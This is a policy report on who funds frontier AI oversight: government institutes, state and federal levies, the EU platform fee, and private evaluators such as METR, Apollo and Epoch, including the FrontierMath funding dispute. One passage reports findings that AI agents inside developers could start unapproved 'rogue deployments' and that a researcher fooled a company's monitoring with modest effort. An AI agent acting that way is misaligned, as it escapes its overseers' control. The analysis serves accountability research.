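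It makes sense to keep some test questions secret from developers, who could train their models to answer them. Keeping the questions secret from everyone else mainly prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are demanding or whether a company has passed them. Secrecy also hurts developers who were not at the meeting, because they must decide whether to join a scheme without knowing its terms.

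The government does have some leverage, however. In June 2026 it used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, and worked with the company on their security before letting them return. Over the following weeks, OpenAI worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model. Both companies might have cooperated anyway, but any developer that refuses a voluntary test now has to consider how the government might respond.

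This makes a simple refusal less likely but doesn't make the testers more independent. The administration decides on export controls and could impose or lift them for reasons unrelated to a test result. A legal right of access like the AI Office's would be narrower and more predictable.

### Ministers and yearly budgets

CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

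The centre has also developed closer ties to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relies on a report by The Information, says that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

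Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, because an overseer with a powerful patron may get a bigger budget but have less freedom to embarrass that patron. Nobody has shown that officials changed a finding, but changes are harder to detect now that publication has ended.

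The administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by 14%. In their slides on the request, Gates and Szakal say the money would help achieve "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". They also mention testing commercial AI for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and studying Chinese models. A centre with those goals could have a conflict of interest even if no AI company paid it anything. It could be very good at finding faults in Chinese models and still be reluctant to publish a report that would reduce an American developer's sales.

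Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. Temporary funding for the government runs out on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A separate bill would give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

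Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying it was too early to know what the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

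OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might want a stronger examiner because it expects to do well and wants customers to believe the result. It might also hope that federal testing will replace stricter state laws. Obernolte is working on a broader proposal that would combine a permanent centre with limits on many state AI laws. The request is useful whatever the company's motive, but an institute whose budget depends partly on developers' lobbying has another reason to stay on good terms with them.

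British ministers can also change what their institute works on. When they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would focus on serious security risks and not on bias or freedom of speech. An elected government is entitled to set such priorities, but a long-term budget or a guarantee of publication would make it harder for ministers to punish the institute for a particular finding.

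### Company money in the Alignment Project

AISI raises money from developers, but not to pay for its own testing. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers working to make AI systems do what people intend. The fund began with just over £15 million, and new backers had brought it to £27 million by the time AISI announced the first grants.

| Backer | Contribution |
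|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | Computing power, amount not given |
| Microsoft | Amount not given |
| Public bodies in the UK, Canada and Australia | Amounts not given |
| Foundations and private investors | Amounts not given |

The figure for OpenAI comes from UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the one for Amazon from the trade publication Security World Market, and the detail about Anthropic from Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By these figures, OpenAI provided 21% of the fund. OpenAI and Amazon together provided up to 39% if Amazon's credits count towards the £27 million, or up to 33% if the credits are additional. Neither combined figure includes Anthropic or Microsoft, so industry's full share is higher.

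AISI runs the selection. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries entered the first round, and AISI shortlisted 101 of them after scoring every proposal on criteria such as feasibility and the strength of the team. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won grants, typically of £50,000 to £1 million.

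OpenAI says its money does not influence this process and only increases the number of "already-vetted" projects that the fund can support. This arrangement is sensible because money that arrives after reviewers have ranked the proposals can extend funding further down the list but can't change the order.

The companies still have a few ways to influence the fund. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, partners may consider paying for projects above the usual limit, and businesses that apply must accept extra terms that reflect the partners' requirements. Expert advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. One of them, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, and another is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Most of the others are university researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent critic of the companies' pace.

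Company money probably affects which research topics are funded more than who wins the funding. The fund's priorities are to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions and to design systems that don't attempt them. Developers need that knowledge for their own products, but they would probably be less willing to pay for research on whether they keep their safety promises.

A bigger difficulty is that AISI raises money from OpenAI and also tests OpenAI's models. The £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) is roughly 9% of AISI's yearly budget. That is below the EU's 15% threshold for company auditors, and the money goes to researchers, not to AISI's testers. Still, AISI's leaders would presumably like OpenAI to give again, and a damning report on its next model might make that less likely.

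There is no sign that this has affected AISI's tests, and the problem would be easy to fix. UK Research and Innovation, a public body that funds science, already backs the project and does not test frontier models. If it collected the companies' money and ran the competition, AISI could advise on the research without asking for donations from the developers it tests.

### New York's assessment on developers

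New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier model developers to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to enforce some of these duties. Large frontier developers will pay for the office.

A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Before it develops, deploys or operates such a model in New York, it must file a statement with the department about its ownership and contacts. It must also pay a pro rata share of the office's operating expenses (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The department assesses each developer's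 share (Davis Polk, 2026). A developer that doesn't pay can owe $1,000 for each day of delay, plus the original sum and the cost of recovering it.

"Pro rata" could mean several things, and the choice of meaning matters when there are so few payers. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and three developers must pay for it. One belongs to a group with revenue of $400 billion, mostly from other businesses, and the other two have revenue of $50 billion each.

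| Method | Largest developer | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $2 million | $2 million |
| By revenue | $4.8 million | $0.6 million |

If the department divided the cost by revenue, one company would provide 80% of the office's money. Any cap on fee dependence would bar a private auditor from relying so heavily on one client. But the office in this example has much less need for a cap, because the developer must pay its share whatever the office finds, whereas a private auditor's client can leave.

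The levy doesn't make the office fully independent. Its superintendent answers to the governor, and state politicians decide how much the department may spend. They could shrink the office to please an AI company, even though taxpayers would save nothing. The US levy that funds oversight of company auditors has the same weakness.

### A federal fee that pays only for a register

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Obernolte put forward in July, would also make developers pay a federal office, but for much less of its work. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. Large frontier developers would have to file a yearly statement of their ownership and contacts, and the under secretary would charge them enough to cover the cost of running the register of those statements.

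The bill's definition of a large developer differs from New York's. It covers companies that, over the previous three years, had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. This would include a company that was spending heavily on its first models but had few customers. A developer that failed to register or pay on time would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

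A register of perhaps a dozen companies costs little to run. But the registration fee could not pay for the under secretary's far more expensive duties, such as writing safety rules, reviewing incident reports and licensing the private organisations that would assess the largest developers. If taxes had to cover them, the office would depend on Congress much as CAISI does.

The narrow fee mainly benefits the developers who pay it. It gives them little reason to complain about the cost, and it gives the under secretary no incentive to expand the office at their expense. The bill would leave the more important assessments to private organisations that developers hire, so its registration fee does little to reduce reliance on client-pays assessments.

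### Europe's fee on large platforms

For several years, the EU has charged some technology companies for their own supervision. Its Digital Services Act regulates how online platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. The Commission directly supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and charges them a yearly fee to cover its costs. The AI Act has no similar fee for developers of general-purpose models.

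In outline, the Commission calculates the fee for a platform like this:

fee = Commission's estimated cost × (platform's average monthly EU users ÷ total for all the platforms charged)

It adjusts for services that it supervised for only part of the year. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous financial year.

Suppose the Commission expects to spend €50 million, and one company has 20% of the users. That company would owe €10 million. But if its net income was €8 billion, its limit would be €4 million, and the Commission would divide the remaining €6 million among companies that had not reached their own limits. A company that made a loss would pay nothing, however many users it had.

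This cap limits what a company pays, but not the share of the Commission's supervision that one company funds. It can concentrate the cost on a few profitable companies. Meta has complained that it and others must pay for loss-making rivals. The same formula would work badly for frontier AI, because some developers have made large losses while building the most capable models. Google could have to pay for the supervision of competitors whose models were just as risky. A limit based on revenue or spending on AI would avoid this.

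Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled in their favour on a point of procedure. The Commission had used a common method to estimate how many users each platform had, but had set it out only in the decisions that set each company's fee. The court held that the method was such an important part of the calculation that it belonged in a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule that the European Parliament or the member states can block.

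The court annulled the two companies' fee decisions but did not question their basic duty to pay. It kept the decisions in effect temporarily and gave the Commission up to 12 months to adopt the method properly, so the Commission did not have to refund the money at once and the supervisors were not left without funds. New York's department could reduce the risk of a similar challenge by defining "pro rata" in a regulation before it sends the first bills.

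### Bargaining and leaving

None of these charges depends on what the overseer finds, and none is set through a formal negotiation like the one between drug companies and the FDA.

| | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | EU platform fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it pays for | The new office's operating expenses | The register of large developers | Supervision of the largest platforms |
| Who sets the amount | Department of Financial Services | Under secretary of commerce | European Commission |
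| How payers divide it | Pro rata | As the under secretary decides | By number of EU users, up to the income limit |
| If one payer leaves | The others pay more | The others pay more | The others pay more, up to their limits |

Companies that pay the levy can still apply pressure in other ways. New York's department must invite public comment on its regulations, and developers can afford to submit detailed comments. They can also lobby the legislators who control the office's spending, or go to court, as Meta and TikTok did.

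If one payer leaves, the overseer loses no money as long as the rest can cover the bill. In the New York example with equal shares, each of the remaining two developers would owe $3 million instead of $2 million. If the department had divided the cost in proportion to revenue and the largest developer left, each of the others would owe five times as much as before. The increase would barely affect their finances, but it would give them a reason to ask for a smaller office. The levy for overseeing company auditors avoids this problem because thousands of companies share it.

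New York's levy is more likely to end because a court or Congress overturns the RAISE Act than because developers leave the state. A large developer is unlikely to give up its New York customers to avoid a bill of a few million dollars. But President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks the RAISE Act could be a prime target. If the act were overturned, New York's office would lose the levy from every developer at once, and a federal fee that covered only a register would not replace it.

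## Nonprofit and commercial evaluators of frontier models

Private evaluators have no government budget and no legal right to test a model, so they need a funder and the developer's permission. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) found that developers run 68% of the evaluations in their own reports, and it also traced who pays for the rest.

### What developers' reports reveal

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. It traces each evaluation to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, about 166 came from outside the developer, or roughly two per report.

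The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' reports, and some get money from developers whose models they help assess. The rest of their funding comes mostly from a small group of foundations, companies and governments. Some concentration would occur even if funders chose evaluators at random, but the measured concentration was significantly greater than chance would produce.

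Developers write the system cards and decide which outside evaluations to mention, so a count based on them would miss a harsh evaluation that a developer left out. It would also miss the work that outsiders published on their own, and there is plenty of it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 248 outside sources on matters such as bias and privacy, along with 186 reports from developers.

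The funding figures have a similar weakness, because the study could trace only the money that evaluators and funders disclosed. An evaluator that kept a developer's payment secret would have looked independent, so the true overlap is probably larger.

Developers usually also decide whether to involve outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) leaves developers to choose when and how deeply to engage an assessor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for third-party replication because OpenAI's framework commits it to outside evaluation only when it thinks a model needs it.

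### METR's rules on money

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI agents can do without human help and whether their developers could lose control of them. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but has not accepted funding from any AI company.

METR also refuses donations that frontier company employees make or direct, which would cover an employee who asks a charitable fund to make the gift. It was once open to employees' donations if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half its funding, so it has in effect replaced a cap with a ban. The ban makes sense for employees who own shares in their company, since they could gain from a favourable report even if the company had no part in the gift.

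METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK's AI Security Institute has also supported METR. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. Because the AI Office can fine developers that METR evaluates, the contract could conceivably give METR a reason to be harsher on them, but it is probably too small to matter much.

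METR accepts free use of developers' models. Developers normally charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering, so the free access supports its general work as well as its tests of those developers' models.

In August 2026, METR reported on a security incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, a hostile blog post that draws on METR's own account, puts the credits that OpenAI donated for this work at roughly $400,000. That is about 8% of what METR, a nonprofit, said each of its three main lines of research could use in 2026, which was about $5 million (*Progress Report*, 2025).

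METR could raise money to buy tokens for public models, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model the developer does not want to share. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats a grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it during the funded period, but treats a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. By this standard, METR's funding is more independent than its access to models.

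### What access costs

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that a company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out, which would matter if its results were worse than the others'.

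The companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details. METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting these redactions to keep good working relationships. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

These terms were still better than earlier ones. The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some previous agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. When METR's staff tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, they had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* describes those tests as informal pilots and says nobody should consider them audits.

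EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six METR staff workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR had about 35 staff in August, so roughly a sixth of them now work with Anthropic's support and permission.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. The law would probably disqualify a company auditor with comparable ties. A funding rule does not address social ties, although METR's disclosure at least lets readers take them into account.

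### Evaluators that work for developers

Apollo Research, which tests for deceptive behaviour, announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its nonprofit host and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It expects to serve developers commercially, and said that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit.

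Apollo has raised money from investors, led by the venture capital firm 50Y, to build products that monitor and control AI coding agents. It still expects philanthropy to pay for its governance work and some of its research. To protect its purpose, it reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and can put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has publicly criticised OpenAI. The board had three seats when Apollo announced this arrangement, so the other directors could outvote him, and they could also outvote two mission directors on a board of six.

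Apollo's products may create a bigger conflict of interest than its evaluations. Apollo is first offering them to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, and it may also test some of these companies' models. If a developer bought Apollo's monitoring software, Apollo would have more to lose from a harsh report. If the developer hadn't bought it, a report that the developer's monitoring was weak would help Apollo sell the software. The first kind of conflict led legislators to restrict auditors' consulting work.

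SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks, charges some companies the cost of an assessment and does other assessments for free. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it keeps control of its analysis. It usually publishes its own report alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't quote its findings out of context.

Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-founded a nonprofit called AVERI to develop methods and standards for AI audits. AVERI accepts money from non-executive employees of frontier developers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding, and that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models. One of AVERI's funders, the AI Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in AI insurance.

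| Organisation | Legal form | Support from developers or their staff | Main safeguards on funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Free tokens, and space and equipment at Anthropic, but no cash | Ban on gifts from frontier company employees |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Costs of some assessments | No payment that depends on results; disclosure in every public report |
| AVERI | Nonprofit | Gifts from non-executive staff; offers of free model use | No majority donor |
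| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Business from frontier developers | Mission directors on the board; some philanthropic funding |

Other evaluators are ordinary companies. Brundage and colleagues list Irregular, a security company, among the main private evaluators of frontier models. Meta owns a stake in the testing company Scale AI, and a limit on fees from each client would not cover that tie.

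### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-known dispute over a developer's funding concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI wanted to create original problems that would challenge the most capable models, and it approached several possible funders before making a deal with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions and owned them. OpenAI also received the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI would withhold for independent checks.

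The contract prevented Epoch from revealing who had paid or how much access OpenAI had. Epoch published its paper on the benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's support. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models such as GPT-4, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

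Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know they were working on an OpenAI project. Epoch had told only some of them that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained about this on LessWrong, an online forum. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

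*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* argues that some contributors might have refused to take part if they had known about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. Some people worry about making AI more capable, and others might have asked OpenAI for more money than they would ask of a nonprofit.

OpenAI could have misused the answers in two main ways. It could have trained o3 on them, which would have made the score meaningless. Or it could have tested several versions of o3 on the problems and kept the best one, which would have raised the score more subtly, without putting any answers into the training data.

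Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the FrontierMath problems. In the discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one reader urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development in any way. It had received them only a few months before announcing the result.

The holdout set was supposed to let Epoch check OpenAI's score, but it wasn't finished when OpenAI announced the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the result but Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet. The holdout set is also small, at 50 problems. A model that could solve 25% of such problems would usually score anywhere from about 13% to 37% by chance, so the holdout could expose gross cheating but might miss a modest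 advantage.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated in December, because the released version was a different model with less computing power and Epoch used a somewhat different set of problems. An independent test is still worth having, since without one the public might have assumed that the product could do what the December model did.

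Epoch has since become much more open. In *Funders*, Epoch AI promises to disclose any industry sponsorship and any agreement giving a company access to data, and says it seeks full editorial independence when choosing projects. It lists paid or joint work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI was a client again in 2026, for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for software to check answers to a new set of unsolved problems. The list omits the fees, so outsiders can't calculate how much Epoch depends on each company.

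Some people in the LessWrong discussions saw nothing wrong with a safety organisation taking developers' money if it disclosed the funding. Disclosure would have dealt with the contributors' complaint, but not with the advantage OpenAI had over its rivals from having the problems and answers. A cap on OpenAI's share of Epoch's income wouldn't have removed that advantage either, since a developer could pay for a small part of a benchmark and still demand a copy.

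### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to Adan and colleagues, an evaluator must at least be able to ask a model open-ended questions, and ideally have access to its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power and time for a thorough test, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the results.

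SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it applies the part on conflicts of interest. Every public report must say whether the developer funded the assessment. SecureBio also discloses other possible conflicts and doesn't let any developer control its work through money or management. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't use this to hide poor results. If a redaction materially affects its conclusions, SecureBio says so in the report.

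These rules would prohibit a contract like the one that kept OpenAI's role in FrontierMath secret. They reveal less about financial dependence, because a statement that a developer paid doesn't show how much the payment mattered to the evaluator. Two evaluators that each received $300,000 for an assessment could truthfully report in the same words that a developer paid them, even if the fee was 3% of one's $10 million annual income and 60% of the other's $500,000.

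A better disclosure would give the developer's share of the evaluator's total income over the past year, with free tokens counted at their list price. The international ethics code for accountants already requires something similar when an auditor depends heavily on one listed client.

Staff from METR and AVERI also helped to write AEF-1, so the evaluators largely set their own rules. They know which conditions are practical, but they have a reason not to make the rules too inconvenient for themselves or the developers who give them access. Brundage, whose colleagues were among the authors, calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding one. *Audit Cards* (2025), an earlier proposal, recommends that reports state who carried out an evaluation, what resources they had and how they protected the integrity of the process.

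### What refusing money costs

METR has to compete for researchers with the companies it evaluates. It advertises salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. Ottenheimer quotes a range of up to $578,583 for a new job in cyberforensics. If METR's 35 staff cost an average of $400,000 each, its payroll would be $14 million a year.

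Donors seem willing to fund METR's high salaries. Beth Barnes, its founder, says METR can raise the money it needs and that a shortage of qualified people is what limits its growth. METR said earlier that fundraising was somewhat limiting its recruitment, so its funding has probably improved. High salaries may also help keep its judgments independent, because staff who earn nearly as much as they would at a developer have less reason to please a future employer.

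Other evaluators may not be able to live on donations as METR does, because METR is the best-known organisation of its kind and donors who want to support independent testing are likely to think of it first. Apollo concluded that it could not rely on donations itself. Its reasons are partly commercial, but it is right that donations, unlike fees, don't rise automatically when developers release more models or when a law requires more audits.

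Whether METR or Apollo is the better example to follow also depends on the type of work. Research into new ways of testing models benefits everyone, so no single developer has much reason to pay for it, and donations suit it well. A routine assessment of one company's product is a normal cost of selling that product, and charities that pay for it are subsidizing some of the most valuable companies in the world. Epoch tries to avoid this by charging companies at least as much as industry consultants would, and it spends any profit mainly on its public research.

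### Dependence on a few donors

An evaluator that refuses developers' money can come to depend heavily on another funder. Epoch publishes the donations it receives of $70,000 or more, and most come from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Coefficient Giving has given Epoch about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other donations with published amounts add up to $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of the published total, which excludes fees and smaller gifts.

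Accounting rules limit how long an auditor can depend heavily on one client. Depending on one donor is different, because the donor usually isn't the subject of the evaluation and doesn't lose sales when the result is bad. But a donor can still influence which questions evaluators ask. Open Philanthropy funded several tests of AI agents that the British and American government institutes later used on frontier models before release. If a donor like this thinks a risk is unimportant, there may be no good test for it.

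Donors can also have a financial interest in a developer. In a post on X accusing Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators, Bass (2026) alleges that Good Ventures, which provides much of Coefficient Giving's money, holds more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares. Bass concludes that METR cannot judge Anthropic fairly because METR's funders depend on Anthropic's success.

Bass's argument has several gaps. METR's published list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, although the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds with their own donors. Bass also claims that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, which contradicts METR's funding policy, and gives no example of a finding that a funder changed. If the figure for the shares is right, the possible conflict is more direct for Epoch, which gets most of its donations from Coefficient Giving. Epoch also invests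 some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it has a small stake in the industry regardless of what its donors own.

Philanthropic funding can also disappear suddenly. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had to draw on its savings. These figures may exaggerate the drop in funding, since charities often record a multi-year grant in the year they receive it. But an evaluator with a single large donor still has to worry about its next grant, much as an auditor worries about losing a client.

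Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that donations are too unpredictable and too small to support all the assessments that governments and the public want. It proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead, as they have done on a small scale with the AI Safety Fund.

### Conflicts of interest and distorted results

There is good evidence that private evaluators have conflicts of interest, much of it from their own disclosures, but very little on whether these conflicts have changed their results.

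In its account of its risk report, METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with developers affected its decisions about what to publish, though it stands by its conclusions. Ottenheimer notes that in the Hugging Face investigation, METR also took OpenAI's advice on the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". This influence on the reports comes from METR's need for access, so METR would face it even if it paid for all its tokens.

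Developers' support has not stopped METR from publishing findings unfavorable to them, though METR might have been harsher without it. Its risk report concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring systems with modest effort.

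To measure any bias, researchers would need to compare evaluators that a developer pays with evaluators it doesn't, using similar tests on the same model, and nobody seems to have done this. The study of system cards recorded who ran and funded each evaluation, but not whether the funding affected the result. Short and colleagues found that who paid made an 8% difference, using data from almost 17,000 factory inspections. The system cards include only 166 or so outside evaluations, spread across many models and risks, so a bias of that size could easily be present but undetectable.

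## Auditors hired by AI developers under the 2026 laws and accord

Donations may support a few evaluators like METR, but they are unlikely to pay for yearly audits of every large AI developer. American lawmakers have so far left that cost with the developers. Illinois has passed a law that requires such audits, a bill in Congress would require them nationally, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. In each case, the company under review chooses and pays the auditor.

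### Illinois's limits on payment

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law on large AI developers and the first to require independent audits. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the change a move from transparency to verification.

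A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it is complying with the law, from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results.

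The ban on financial interests would presumably have stopped Meta from hiring Scale AI as its auditor, because Meta owns a large stake in the company. It is less clear whether an auditor could also sell consulting to the developer. McDermott describes the rule as allowing no financial interest "other than payment for the service", which might rule out consulting fees. If regulators and courts read "financial interest" to mean only shares and loans, an auditor could earn more from advising a developer than from auditing it.

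The ban on contingent payment rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer could still pay in full for a harsh audit in 2028 and hire a different auditor in 2029. Neither law firm's account of the payment rules mentions a limit on the share of an auditor's income that one developer may provide, so an audit firm with a single AI client could apparently do the work. European rules, by contrast, would treat an accounting firm as dependent on a listed client that supplied more than 15% of its fees.

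### Compliance audits in the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has nearly the same rules on money. They would apply to the companies that would pay the bill's registration fee. Each would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. The bill's new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, so a developer could not pass the audit easily by promising almost nothing.

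The bill bans payments that depend on the audit's results, and it bans auditors and developers from having financial interests in each other. It does not define a financial interest, so free use of a developer's models, which METR accepts, might or might not count as one. The bill also has no list of banned services like the one Congress wrote for company auditors after Enron.

The audit report would have to name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor would have to sign it. This partly answers the objection that individual auditors write lenient reports while their firms bear the loss, because a bad audit would also damage the lead auditor's reputation.

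Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It could remove trade secrets and security details, among other things, but would have to justify each redaction. The bill is unclear about what the government would see. One provision gives the under secretary access to the redacted report, while another makes the developer send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. An auditor has more reason to be careful if a government official can read the whole report, so Congress should clarify this before passing the bill.

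### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the under secretary. An auditor would check whether the developer had kept its promises, while the IVO would judge whether those promises and the developer's other measures against catastrophic risk were good enough.

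Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits or the risk, so an IVO could easily be biased towards its client without noticing. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could also justify a great deal of risk.

The bill is less specific about paying IVOs than about paying auditors. Its ban on contingent fees, in the section on auditors, covers only compliance audits, and the section on IVOs has no such ban. Instead, the under secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. IVOs would have to report their sources of funding and revenue, and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. An applicant would get a licence only if it had "demonstrated its independence from the artificial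 intelligence industry".

Congress presumably means to let an IVO take some money from AI companies, since developers would be hiring it. The under secretary would have to decide how much to allow. The bill sets no numerical cap on how much an IVO may depend on fees, but its instruction to ensure "adequate independence" seems broad enough to allow one.

IVOs would have stronger protections after they were hired:

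- An IVO would report at least every six months, and would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. State attorneys general could also ask to receive the reports.
- The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about any recommended changes. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether that was enough.
- If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the model.
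- The under secretary could order another assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce an earlier finding.

Because an IVO would send its reports to the developer and the government at the same time, the developer could not keep a damaging report from the government. The developer could still influence a draft, because nothing in the section forbids an IVO to discuss its findings before submitting them.

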